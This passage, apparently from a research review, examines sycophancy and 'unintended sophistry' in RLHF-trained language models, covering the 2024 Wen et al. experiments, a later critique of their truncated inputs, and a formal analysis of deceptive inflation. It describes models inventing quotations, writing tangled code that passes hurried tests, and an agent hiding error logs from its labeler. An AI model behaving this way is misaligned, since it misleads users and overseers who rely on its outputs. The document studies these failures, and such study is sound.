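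Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. During that training, it became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users said they liked and to repeat their mistakes about who wrote a poem. Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier training contributed too, though reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalized it. But when the researchers used the same reward model, which was based partly on human labels, to choose the best of up to 32 responses from another model, sycophantic answers to factual questions and repeated mistakes about poems became less common.

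Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) later measured sycophancy in 13 saved versions of models from five families, ranging from raw text predictors to released assistants, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They found two sycophantic behaviors with different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the raw models and present in every version with further training. That training includes supervised learning on example answers, so the result alone does not show that preference labels cause the behavior. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

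### Convincing answers to mistaken beliefs

Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people choose a sycophantic answer over a correct one. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive responses that agreed with each. They compared these with short corrections written by people and longer corrections in which the model explained the mistake.

Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic response above the short correction 95% of the time, partly because the short corrections gave no details. When the corrections were longer, it usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. The researchers deliberately made the test severe by using another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 sycophantic responses, without selecting the corrections the same way.

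Five people then judged each pair, a sycophantic response and a longer correction, without the internet or any other way to check facts. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The paper shows their choices only in a chart, and the 95% and 45% figures do not measure them.

These evaluators did not already hold the mistaken beliefs, so their errors show that a falsehood can persuade people, not that people enjoy agreement with their own opinions. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes sycophancy research more generally for not evaluating how people perceive the responses. Users who hold a belief may judge agreement with it more favorably than people who don't. This became a practical concern with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025.

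Sharma and colleagues also had Claude 2's reward model choose among 4,096 responses from a model they had told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, at least one response was truthful about 75% of the time, but the reward model chose a truthful one only about 25% of the time. It therefore chose an untruthful response in roughly two-thirds of the cases where a truthful one was available.

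## 2024: evaluators accept more wrong answers and programs after training

In Sharma and colleagues' test, the persuasive falsehoods came from models instructed to agree with a misconception. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes more convincing without such instructions. They trained three policies, and for each one, people accepted more of its wrong outputs than of the starting model's.

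All three policies trained against an automatic reward that stood in for human approval. People judged only the outputs of the starting model and the finished policy, so no labeler rewarded any of these policies for a misleading answer during training.

The researchers call this "U-Sophistry", for unintended sophistry. It occurs when RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that it is right even when it is wrong, without its developers intending this. The definition does not depend on the model's aims, if it has any. In intended sophistry, researchers produce misleading behavior on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people, training it on examples of sabotage or giving it a reward that they know it can exploit. Such experiments can show what a misleading model would do, but not whether normal training produces one.

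Wen and colleagues looked for unintended sophistry by checking whether human approval rose more than correctness and whether evaluators made more mistakes, especially by accepting wrong outputs.

### Three substitutes for human approval

Two of the policies answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for the choice. Both started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, after supervised training on 531 examples of answers with arguments.

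One of them trained against a reward model fitted to earlier human judgments of answers and arguments, with 8,525 training examples. The judgments came from a debate experiment in which people evaluated arguments written by other people or by GPT-4. The evaluators were told to do their best and had no time limit.

The other policy was trained against a general reward model fitted to 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter any prompt, read responses from two models and vote for the better one. Developers widely use these votes to compare and advertise their models, so a reward model fitted to them is not an unusual choice.

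The third policy, which wrote programs, started from DeepSeek-Coder, another model with 7 billion parameters, after supervised training on solutions to 2,148 programming problems. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they first watched how people checked programs. In a pilot, evaluators relied mostly on running each program on small inputs they chose themselves. They wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers.

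To imitate this habit, the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simpler if more of the starting model's programs passed it.

They later compared this reward with their human evaluators' verdicts. The correlation was 0.59, against 0.63 between one person and another. Human verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with true correctness. If two judges each approve half of the programs, a correlation of r means that they agree on a share (1 + r)/2 of them. On that assumption, a person would agree with the two-test reward about 80% of the time, with a second person about 82%, and with a perfect judge about 75%. The reward therefore predicted these evaluators' verdicts almost as well as another person did, and better than true correctness did.

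The two-test reward also did not reward the policy for handling harder cases, because a program that handled two simple inputs and failed on everything else earned as much as a correct one. A developer with a full set of tests would normally train on all of them, so this reward makes sense only as a model of hurried human checking, which is how Wen and colleagues used it.

### Judging against the clock

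The reading questions needed correct answers that did not depend on hurried judgment. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging 5,159 tokens. Question writers read each passage in full and earned bonuses for questions that people could answer with unlimited time but not by skimming. To test this, other people were given 45 seconds per question and could see the passage for 40 of those seconds. On half of the questions, most of them chose a wrong answer.

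The correct answers were decided by a majority vote of the writer and several readers who had no time limit. Three new readers, also with no time limit, went through a sample of the passages, and their majority vote matched these answers 93.5% of the time. Correctness was therefore still a human judgment, but it was made by people who had read the text.

Wen and colleagues reduced each question's four options to the correct answer and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting. Their evaluators saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's answer with its argument, and had 3 minutes to decide which option was right. The passages averaged about 3,900 words. At 250 words a minute, an evaluator could read only about a fifth of an average passage in that time, and so could do little more than look up the argument's claims.

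The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests. Evaluators had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. The interface blocked copying so that they could not paste the code into ChatGPT to check it.

The team hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers and kept 35 after a training phase. Most of them said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. The team removed the others for being too inaccurate, in particular for agreeing blindly with the model's arguments. It also hired 20 people, mostly computer science and electronic engineering students, to judge programs, and kept 10 after removing those who had cheated or written careless tests. After this screening, the remaining evaluators should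 have been harder to mislead than the average recruit.

The evaluators judged both models' outputs for 250 questions per task without being told which model had produced each output. No evaluator saw the same question twice, because someone who had already worked through a passage might have done better the second time.

Evaluators stated how confident they were that an output was correct, choosing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. For reading questions, a right verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, the pay depended on confidence:

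| Verdict on a program | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (100%) | $9 | $1 |
| Fairly confident (75%) | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure (50%) | $2 | $2 |

This payment scheme strongly favored confident answers. An evaluator who thought a program was 75% likely to be correct could expect $7 for claiming certainty and $3.50 for reporting 75%. An evaluator with no idea could expect $5 for a confident guess and $2 for answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability. Because "unsure" counted as not accepting a program, the scheme may have led people to accept more wrong programs. But it applied equally to both models, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them.

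### Approval rose, correctness hardly did

In all three experiments, evaluators approved more outputs after training, but correctness barely improved. Their error rate, which includes both wrong outputs they approved and correct outputs they did not approve, rose each time. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs in the comparison that they approved.

| | Answers, reward from earlier judgments | Answers, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs, reward from two tests |
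|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False-positive rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False-positive rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Guessing at random between two answers gives an error rate of 50%. The evaluators did only slightly better than that when judging the model before training. They did worse than that with the first policy, so they would have made fewer mistakes by guessing.

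Training did not make the models much better at answering the reading questions. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique in ICLR Blogposts, reports that correctness went from about 52% to about 50% in the Chatbot Arena experiment. The critique also found that the training setup truncated inputs, and it failed to replicate the result for this reward model after fixing the problem. A policy at this level is guessing, so about half of its arguments defend a wrong answer.

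The changes in approval and error also reveal which outputs gained approval. Let a be the share of all outputs that are correct and approved, b the share that are wrong and approved, and c the share that are correct. Then

approval = a + b

error = b + (c − a)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives approval − error = 2a − c. The change in a is therefore half of the rise in approval, minus half of the rise in error, plus half of any rise in correctness. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the results are:

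| | Change in correct and approved outputs | Change in wrong and approved outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, reward from earlier judgments | −4.8 points | +10.8 points |
| Answers, reward from Chatbot Arena | +1.0 point | +8.4 points |
| Programs, reward from two tests | about 0 | about +14 points |

For each point that correctness rose, half a point would move from the right column to the left, and a fall would do the opposite, but correctness changed so little that this hardly matters. Nearly all of the additional approval went to wrong outputs, and in the first experiment people also approved fewer of the correct ones. If the policies had only learned to explain themselves more clearly, one would expect correct answers to gain approval too.

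A developer with only the human verdicts would have thought all three training runs succeeded. Wen and colleagues point out that many published comparisons of language models rely on such verdicts, often from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each. Developers usually discover a bad policy by reading a few of its outputs, but the researchers doubt that this would work here, because the outputs can mislead developers too.

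### What the headline figures measure

In the summary published with their paper, Wen and colleagues report that the false-positive rate increased "by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS". These figures are percentage points. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. A relative increase of 24.1% would have raised the QuALITY rate to only 51%.

When the starting model and the first policy both answered a question wrongly, evaluators accepted about 41% of the starting model's answers and 65% of the policy's, an increase of 24 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms. The increase was almost the same, at 23.5 points, for the policy trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which the headline leaves out.

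Comparing the models only on questions that both got wrong keeps the false-positive rate from rising merely because training fixed obvious errors. Suppose a starting model gives 50 wrong answers, 20 with obvious errors that nobody accepts and 30 with subtle errors that people accept 60% of the time. People then accept 18 of the 50, a false-positive rate of 36%. If training corrects the 20 obvious errors and changes nothing else, people accept 18 of the remaining 30, and the rate rises to 60% even though no answer has become more convincing. The resulting rates, however, don't describe all the wrong outputs a user might see.

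The restriction makes the comparison cleaner for the reading questions than for the programs. Each question had only two options, so when both models were wrong, they had chosen the same answer and differed only in their arguments. Two wrong programs, however, can contain very different errors, and one may fail on inputs that people rarely try. The rise for programs therefore reflects changes in both how the code looked and which errors it contained.

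The samples were fairly small. For each comparison, the researchers drew about 100 questions that both models got right, about 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. They then weighted the results to estimate the overall rates of approval, correctness and error. The study took 150 hours of human work, roughly what one judgment per output would require. With 100 outputs from each model and one judgment of each, the margin of error is about 13 points either way for both the 24-point difference and the 18-point difference for programs. An increase is well supported, but its size is uncertain. The starting model's false-positive rate on reading questions was 41.0% in one experiment and 46.7% in the other, which suggests how much the choice of questions and evaluators could matter.

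### An answer with fabricated evidence

One question asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Option A was that this could improve the publications overall. Option B, the wrong one, was that it would bring publishers more money. The starting model and the policy both chose B.

The starting model based its argument on what seemed generally plausible. It wrote that open access lowers the cost of publishing because publishers no longer need to charge readers and can spend the money they would have earned from subscriptions on other things. This is contradictory because a publisher that stops selling subscriptions does not have that money.

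The policy's argument consisted largely of what looked like quotations from the passage. The first was genuine. Apart from one stray letter, it matched the opening of the chapter, including an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. The second was invented. It attributed to "Robert Kiley and colleagues" a 2008 estimate that open access would raise Australia's gross domestic product by $25.8 million a year, or 0.03%. The chapter mentions a study of Australia but does not contain this estimate. The two numbers are also inconsistent, because 0.03% of Australia's output at the time would have been around $300 million.

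Neither quotation supports option B. A gain for the whole economy is not income for publishers, and the chapter later says that no new money is needed and that open access would lower some publishers' profit margins. An evaluator would have had to find that discussion, far from the quoted lines, within 3 minutes.

The evaluator who judged the argument agreed with it, citing the "statement and statistics in the article". The mistake is understandable, because someone who searched the passage for "$1.7 billion" would have found it at once and might have trusted the rest. Relying on such matches worked well for labelers in the 2019 summarization project, where text copied from the source was almost always accurate. Here the policy's real quotation was also accurate, but it was irrelevant to the question.

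The starting model already made up evidence before RLHF, but Wen and colleagues found that its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and that the policy's convinced evaluators more easily. From reading the arguments and the evaluators' comments, they also found that the starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The policy more often stuck to its choice.

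An orderly argument could also hide a bad step. Another question was how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones. The correct answer was that hybrid journals publish some articles openly and keep others behind a paywall. Both the starting model and the trained policy instead chose the answer that hybrid journals follow "green" practices and full journals "gold" ones. The starting model explained that hybrid journals mix green and gold, and an evaluator objected that this could not then be the difference. The policy wrote that hybrid journals let authors pay for open access and are therefore green, while full journals only let authors pay and are therefore gold. The evaluator found this logic reasonable, although it draws opposite labels from the same fact about payment.

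These are selected examples. The researchers did not count how many of the policy's arguments contained invented quotations or hidden gaps in logic, so the examples illustrate the rise in false positives but do not show how much each kind of argument contributed to it.

### A program that passed the evaluators' tests

One of the programming problems comes from *Text Document Analysis*, an exercise on the programming contest website Codeforces. The input is a line of letters, underscores and parentheses. A word is an unbroken run of letters. The program must print the length of the longest word outside parentheses, followed by the number of words inside them.

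The policy's program reads the line one character at a time and counts letters until a word ends. If the word ends at an underscore, the program treats it as a candidate for the longest word outside parentheses. If the word ends at a parenthesis, the program adds one to the number of words inside them. The program never properly checks where the word was, so it doesn't count a word inside parentheses that is followed by an underscore, and it counts a word outside as inside if an opening parenthesis comes right after it.

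Codeforces prints four examples with the problem. Tracing the program by hand gives these results:

| Input | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| `_Hello_Vasya(and_Petya)__bye_(and_OK)` | 5 4 | 5 3 |
| `_a_(_b___c)__de_f(g_)__h__i(j_k_l)m__` | 2 6 | 2 4 |
| `(LoooonG)__shOrt__(LoooonG)` | 5 2 | 5 2 |
| `(___)` | 0 0 | 0 0 |

In the first example, the program misses "and" twice and wrongly counts "Vasya", so it reports three words instead of four. It also ignores an outside word at the end of the line, so for the input "hello" it would print 0 0 instead of 5 0.

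The program works when each pair of parentheses holds at most one word and underscores surround everything else. Such inputs are easy to invent and check by eye. The program passed all four tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator declared it correct with 100% confidence, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

The starting model's program failed the evaluator's first test because it read the first line of the input, which gives the length of the text, as the text itself. It passed none of the APPS tests. In this case the policy's program was better but still bad, and it had improved just enough to pass a quick check.

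In another case, the policy's program was worse than the starting model's but more convincing. The task was to determine whether rearranging a list of 1s and −1s could make a given stretch of it add up to zero. The starting model's program tested this in a separate function called "check", where the evaluator easily found the mistake. The policy's program had no separate functions and used nested loops and conditions. The evaluator resorted to writing tests, and the program passed them all. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, while the policy's passed only 26.8%.

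The policy's wrong programs generally had fewer separate functions and more complex branching than the starting model's. They also contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators who could neither follow the code nor spot a familiar error had to rely on tests, and the policy had been trained to pass simple ones.

Training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, and people under time pressure also write easy tests, so success on one set carried over to the other. Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict the tests that people write, but the simpler explanation is enough. The policy needed no information about the evaluators beyond what the researchers had built into the reward.

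The harder-to-read code needs a different explanation, because the reward depended only on the results of running the programs. No labeler or reward model preferred tangled code, so it must have been a by-product of training, perhaps because the supervised model's tidier style was not rewarded and gradually disappeared.

### Checks on the evaluators

Reduced effort does not seem to explain why evaluators made more mistakes after training. On reading questions, they used the full 3 minutes for both models, but this is weak evidence because the time limit could have hidden a difference in effort. The evidence is stronger for programs. Evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the starting model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's.

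The researchers also compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models, to check whether a few gullible people had produced the result. The rate was higher for the policy among 71% of evaluators in the experiment with earlier judgments, 76% in the one with Chatbot Arena votes and 90% in the one with programs. If training had made no difference, the probability of so large an average rise would have been 0.003 for each of the reading experiments and 0.049 for programs, where there were only ten evaluators. The last figure is just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

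After training, evaluators also marked more wrong answers to reading questions as certainly correct. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in judgments that they were correct with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues think evaluators knew the programming problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs, even though the pay scheme gave them a strong reason to claim certainty.

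The reward models were trained on judgments from people other than the evaluators. Chatbot Arena's voters had judged responses to all kinds of prompts, and the earlier judges of answers and arguments had worked without a time limit. The policies still became more convincing to the new group, so they had not just fitted the quirks of one set of labelers. Collecting labels from these evaluators during training would probably not have helped, since they accepted 65% or 70% of wrong answers.

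### Training on correctness instead

As a control, the researchers also trained policies on the true reward. The question-answering policy was rewarded only when it chose the right answer, and the programming policy only when its program passed every test in APPS. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions in each task.

Correctness now improved on both tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased far less than it had with the imitation rewards. Whether reinforcement learning makes errors more convincing therefore depends on the reward, and the training code could improve a model that received a useful reward.

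The control is less informative for reading questions than for programs. Training did not reward the policy's arguments on reading questions, and they were generally unconvincing. Evaluators often answered that they were unsure, which does not count as a false positive when the answer is wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from poor arguments for all answers, right or wrong, rather than greater honesty about the wrong ones. On programs, evaluators became more confident and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct, which is closer to what a developer would want.

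Wen and colleagues conclude that flaws in the training reward led the policies to exploit human weaknesses. The control, which used the true reward, supports the claim that the reward was at fault. It doesn't show whether the reward had learned people's bad habits or lacked the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the true reward has neither flaw.

The team also tried to detect wrong programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The method had scored 99.3 out of 100 on a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance on the policy.

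### How far the result reaches

The experiments covered questions about long passages and algorithmic programming, where researchers can check whether an answer is correct. Wen and colleagues expect the same problem in open-ended questions and ordinary software engineering, because human judgment has weaknesses there too, but they did not test this.

The researchers also did not vary the evaluators' skill or time. Those who judged answers were all experienced readers and native English speakers, and those who judged programs all knew Python. The researchers considered the time limits of 3 and 10 minutes decent but not generous. People might have rejected many of the same arguments if they had an hour per passage, as in Pang and colleagues' checks. They might have accepted more if they had less time or knew less about programming.

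Finally, evaluators could only give a verdict on the whole output and a level of confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether evaluators who give more detailed feedback would be harder to mislead. For instance, an evaluator who had to mark whether each quotation in the open-access argument was genuine would at least have had to search for the Australian estimate.

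## 2025 and 2026: re-running the 2024 experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to extend Wen and colleagues' study by training on feedback from an AI instead of people. When they ran the original code, they found that it left most of each reading passage out of the policy's input and all of it out of the reward model's input. They posted their critique on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025, and a version appeared in ICLR Blogposts in 2026.

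The three researchers accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products that learn from their users. But they doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how much it happens in standard RLHF, where labelers make the judgments.

### Most of each passage was missing

Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and reproduced the original pattern, with training reward rising while correctness fell slightly. But each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they released already answered B to 88.5% of the questions. If the correct answers are split evenly between the two letters, a policy that always gives the same letter gets half the questions right without using the passage.

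The likely cause was that the code preparing the policy's input kept only about the first 482 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens, so the model's limit did not require cutting so much.

Chandna and colleagues estimated how many questions the policy could still answer by giving GPT-4o each passage in full and in its cut form, and asking whether the cut version was enough to identify the correct answer unambiguously. GPT-4o judged only 11.4% of the cut training passages and 13.6% of the cut validation passages sufficient. With the full passages, it answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly. A policy that answered correctly whenever the cut passage was sufficient and guessed on the rest would get about 56% right in training (0.114 + 0.886/2 = 0.557) and about 57% in validation. Training could therefore improve only slightly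 on the starting model's 52%.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, but no part of the passage. They would therefore give the same score to a true argument and a false one that sounded equally good.

| | Access to the passage | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy during training | About the first 482 tokens | Does not apply |
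| Both reward models | None | Does not apply |
| Judges in the earlier debate experiment | Not the whole passage, but a tool checked quotations | None |
| Evaluators in the 2024 study | Whole passage | 3 minutes |
| Readers who decided the correct answers | Whole passage | None |

The 2024 paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model was not given the passage because the judges in the debate experiment had not seen all of it either. But in some versions of that experiment, the judges also read arguments for both answers, and the tool marked which quotations came from the passage.

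Such a tool would have flagged the invented Australian estimate in the open-access example. The policy's one genuine quotation in that example came from the start of the chapter. This is consistent with the policy having only the opening, but one example is weak evidence.

The programming task had similar limits. The code cut both problem descriptions and the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which removed the end of about 30% of the descriptions (35% in the critique's summary). Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs favored denser code, because a program that is cut off will usually fail its tests. That could help explain why the policy's programs became harder to read even though their reward depended only on test results. However, they did not measure whether the programs became shorter, and a short program need not have complicated branching. They would be somewhat surprised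 if the limits explained most of the effect on programs.

### A rerun with full passages

Chandna and colleagues then trained a new question-answering policy with a general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 couldn't take in texts that long, so they replaced it with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The new policy had to reason before answering, whereas the original had named its answer first and then defended it.

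They also rewrote the instructions. They told the reward model to assess whether the answer was correct, and told the policy that a fact checker would compare its quotations with the passage and that unverified quotations would count against it.

Correctness rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, and the policy no longer favored one letter. On the training curve, correctness rose from 36% to 70%. Guessing between two options should give 50%, so the curve probably started lower because some responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. Part of the rise came from the policy learning to finish its responses, but the final rate of about 70% is well above what guessing would produce.

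To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers kept the new model and instructions but cut the policy's passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Correctness fell to little better than guessing, so access to the passages accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while correctness fell, did not return.

The critics write that the exploitation of the reward model in the original experiment was "entirely due" to the missing information, but their own test contradicts this. The same information was missing and the pattern was absent, so the change of model or of instructions must have mattered too. They did not test the two changes separately. Each run needed eight A100 processors for about three days, and they could do only one run at a time. If the quotation check stayed in place when they withheld the passages, the reward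 model still had some evidence about the text that the original one lacked.

The pattern the critics looked for is also fragile. In the original experiment, correctness fell by only about 2 percentage points, and two runs with the same settings could easily differ by that much. Wen and colleagues' conclusion required only that approval rise more than correctness, not that correctness fall. In the rerun with cut passages, the training reward rose while correctness stayed near chance, which is closer to the 2024 result than the critics' description suggests. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, so it is unknown whether people would have accepted more of that policy's wrong answers.

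They argue that a policy must exploit its reward model before it can mislead people in the same way, so a rerun without such exploitation counts against the original finding. The argument is reasonable for the overall result, but it does not establish how convincing the remaining errors are, because a policy can be right more often and still be more persuasive when it is wrong.

If people accepted wrong answers from the rerun's models at the 2024 rates, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after, they would be misled slightly less often after training. The starting model was wrong 51% of the time and the trained policy 28%, so people would accept a wrong answer to 24% of all questions before training and 20% after. However, each remaining error would be harder to catch.

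### The original team's reply

The forum version of the critique includes a reply from the original team that the ICLR version leaves out. The team describes its experiment as a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology for a system built or chosen to study a particular flaw. The team says its design included the flaws in the reward models but not the effect on people. It had not told the policies to deceive anyone, trained them on examples of deception or directly rewarded deception.

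They also defend the two main limits. They write that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to do so. Withholding the passage from the reward model imitates labelers who cannot check a long article in the time they have, and follows earlier research in which judges know less by design than the models they supervise.

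The first defense is true of cutting in general, but it does not justify this cut, which used less than an eighth of the length Llama 2 could handle. A developer who noticed that almost nine in ten training questions had become unanswerable would normally consider that a fault.

The comparison with hurried labelers is better, but it fits the experiment only loosely. A labeler with 3 minutes can search the passage for a quotation, as the 2024 evaluators could, but the reward model could not look anything up. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit. Labelers being short of time is also no reason to hide the passage from the policy.

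The two sides also disagree about whether to call the behavior intended. Chandna and colleagues think the experiment belongs with studies that produce misleading behavior on purpose, but also that its limits were bugs, which nobody intends. The original team says that the behavior was unintended, yet it calls the flaws in the reward a design choice. It is more useful to ask whether developers normally train models this way. The original team claimed in its 2024 paper that they do, and contrasted its own "standard, innocuous practices" with an earlier study whose rewards researchers had designed to be exploited. A reward model that judges arguments about a text it cannot see does not fit that description well.

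### What the paper disclosed

Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions these features of the setup, but this is only partly correct. A table of training data in the paper's appendix lists the first reward model's inputs as the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument, so a careful reader could have concluded that this reward model never received the passage.

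However, the same table lists only the question and answer options as the policy's input, although the code also supplied the opening of the passage and the policy's arguments quote from it. A reader could therefore have assumed that the table left out the passage everywhere as shorthand. For the Chatbot Arena reward model, the table describes only the votes used to fit it, not what it received when it scored the policy's arguments. The paper also does not mention that the passages were cut. It gives their average length as about 5,000 tokens, which suggests that the policy received much more of each passage than it did.

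### The control that should have struggled

A control experiment in the original study raises a problem for the critique. Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly and found that it improved, which they took as a sign that their training code worked. But if the answer was usually missing from the input, it is not obvious how the policy could learn to answer more questions correctly.

The improvement may have been small, since the paper's discussion of the control doesn't include its size and the estimated ceiling of 57% leaves room for a gain of a few points over 52%. GPT-4o also judged whether a cut passage settled the answer unambiguously, so an opening that only hinted at the answer would have counted as insufficient while still helping the policy beat chance. The options may also have contained clues. If correct options tended to be more specific than wrong ones, for instance,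 a policy rewarded for correctness could learn to pick the more specific option without reading the passage. A gain of 4 points would be easy to reconcile with the critics' figures, but a rise to 70% would suggest that the control had more of the text or that GPT-4o had underestimated how much the openings revealed.

If the control ran under the same limits, cutting the policy's input cannot explain the whole effect, because policies with equally short inputs misled people far less when their reward was accurate. The reward must then have contributed. This reasoning is stronger for programs than for reading questions, because the control for reading questions did not reward convincing arguments.

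### When labelers see only part of the evidence

The rerun cannot show what happens in general when the judge has less information than the policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes that situation mathematically. It assumes that a labeler sees part of what a policy did, forms a belief about the rest and prefers the option with the higher expected value, with some randomness in the choice.

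Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value, and G_obs(s) the value the labeler expects after seeing only part of it. The labeler's choices reveal G_obs, so ordinary RLHF trains the policy to maximize the average of G_obs, written J_obs. Developers want it to maximize J, the average of G. Collecting more labels does not close this gap, because the analysis already assumes an unlimited number of comparisons. The labeler can be wrong about an outcome in two directions:

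E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

E⁺ measures how much the labeler overestimates the outcome, and E⁻ how much the labeler underestimates it. At most one is above zero for a given outcome, so G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻.

If the truly best policy does not look best to the labeler, and the policy that looks best is not truly best, then switching from the first to the second raises J_obs and lowers J. The switch therefore raises J_obs − J, which is the average of overestimation minus underestimation, E⁺ − E⁻. That can happen only if the average overestimation rises, the average underestimation falls, or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call the fall in underestimation "overjustification", because the policy gives up some true value to make its work look better. Their theorem states that the best-looking policy must show at least one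 of the two, provided that what happened fully determines what the labeler sees.

In the main example, an agent installs software and the labeler reads only the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so an empty log may mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it failed and hid the error. The following values are invented to show how the result depends on the labeler's suspicion. A successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and skipping the task 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success produces the same log whether or not the agent added the command.

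| Agent's choice | True average value | Apparent value to a trusting labeler | Apparent value to a suspicious labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 | −4.5 |
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

The trusting labeler thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of concealing a failure, and the suspicious one thinks the chance is 90%. With these values, hiding errors looks best to any labeler who puts the chance below 80%. Labelers who learned that the policy always hid its errors would become suspicious, and hiding would stop earning a higher reward. But they would not learn this from new logs of the same policy, just as new clips from the same camera would not have exposed the robot's false grasp.

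A labeler's suspicion can cause the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves the log empty, and the labeler tends to assume the agent did nothing. The policy then learns to print a long, detailed log as proof of its work, although the labeler would have preferred not to read it.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the average of E⁺ is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, and the average of E⁻ is the share that are correct but rejected. In the 2024 experiments, nearly all of the added approval went to wrong outputs, so overestimation rose, as the theory predicts. This is only weak support for the theory, because whenever approval rises more than correctness, overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall, whatever the cause.

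Lang and colleagues cite the 2024 study as empirical evidence for this kind of deceptive behavior, but their model assumes that the policy has full information and only the labeler's view is limited. In the study, the policies that answered reading questions received less than a tenth of the average passage. The theory concerns a policy that could do better work but earns more reward by appearing to do well. A policy that lacks the answer can hardly do better work, so it can improve little except its argument.

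The theory also assumes that labelers form a complete set of beliefs about everything they cannot see and that training reaches the best possible policy, but neither is true in practice. The paper's experiments used simulated labelers and the two small installation tasks. Lang and colleagues tested four cases in which ordinary RLHF learned the wrong action. When the learning system was also given the labeler's beliefs about the unseen part, it chose the best action in three of them. In the fourth, the labeler's choices were consistent with several different sets of values, so a correct model of the labeler's beliefs was not enough to identify the right one.

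### What still stands

The problems in the training code do not invalidate the human measurements, because neither the evaluators' verdicts nor the correct answers came from the reward models. Evaluators accepted more wrong outputs from these three policies than from the initial models.

The implications of the measurements for ordinary RLHF are disputed, and the dispute affects the two tasks differently. For reading questions, the measurements support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Training can make wrong answers more convincing without making correct ones more common when the policy usually cannot find the answer and its reward model cannot check it. This could still matter in practice, because people often ask assistants questions that the available documents do not answer. But this result does not show what happens when the policy and the reward model both have the relevant text,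 and the rerun suggests that correctness can then improve substantially.

The critique applies less to the programming result, because around two-thirds of the problem descriptions were complete and the two-test reward imitated how people had checked programs in the pilot. Chandna and colleagues did not train a programming policy, so they have not shown that the effect would shrink with longer inputs and outputs.

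A direct test would have people judge wrong answers from both the rerun's starting model and its trained policy, with the passage in front of them and the same 3-minute limit. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

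## 2025 and 2026: product users as labelers

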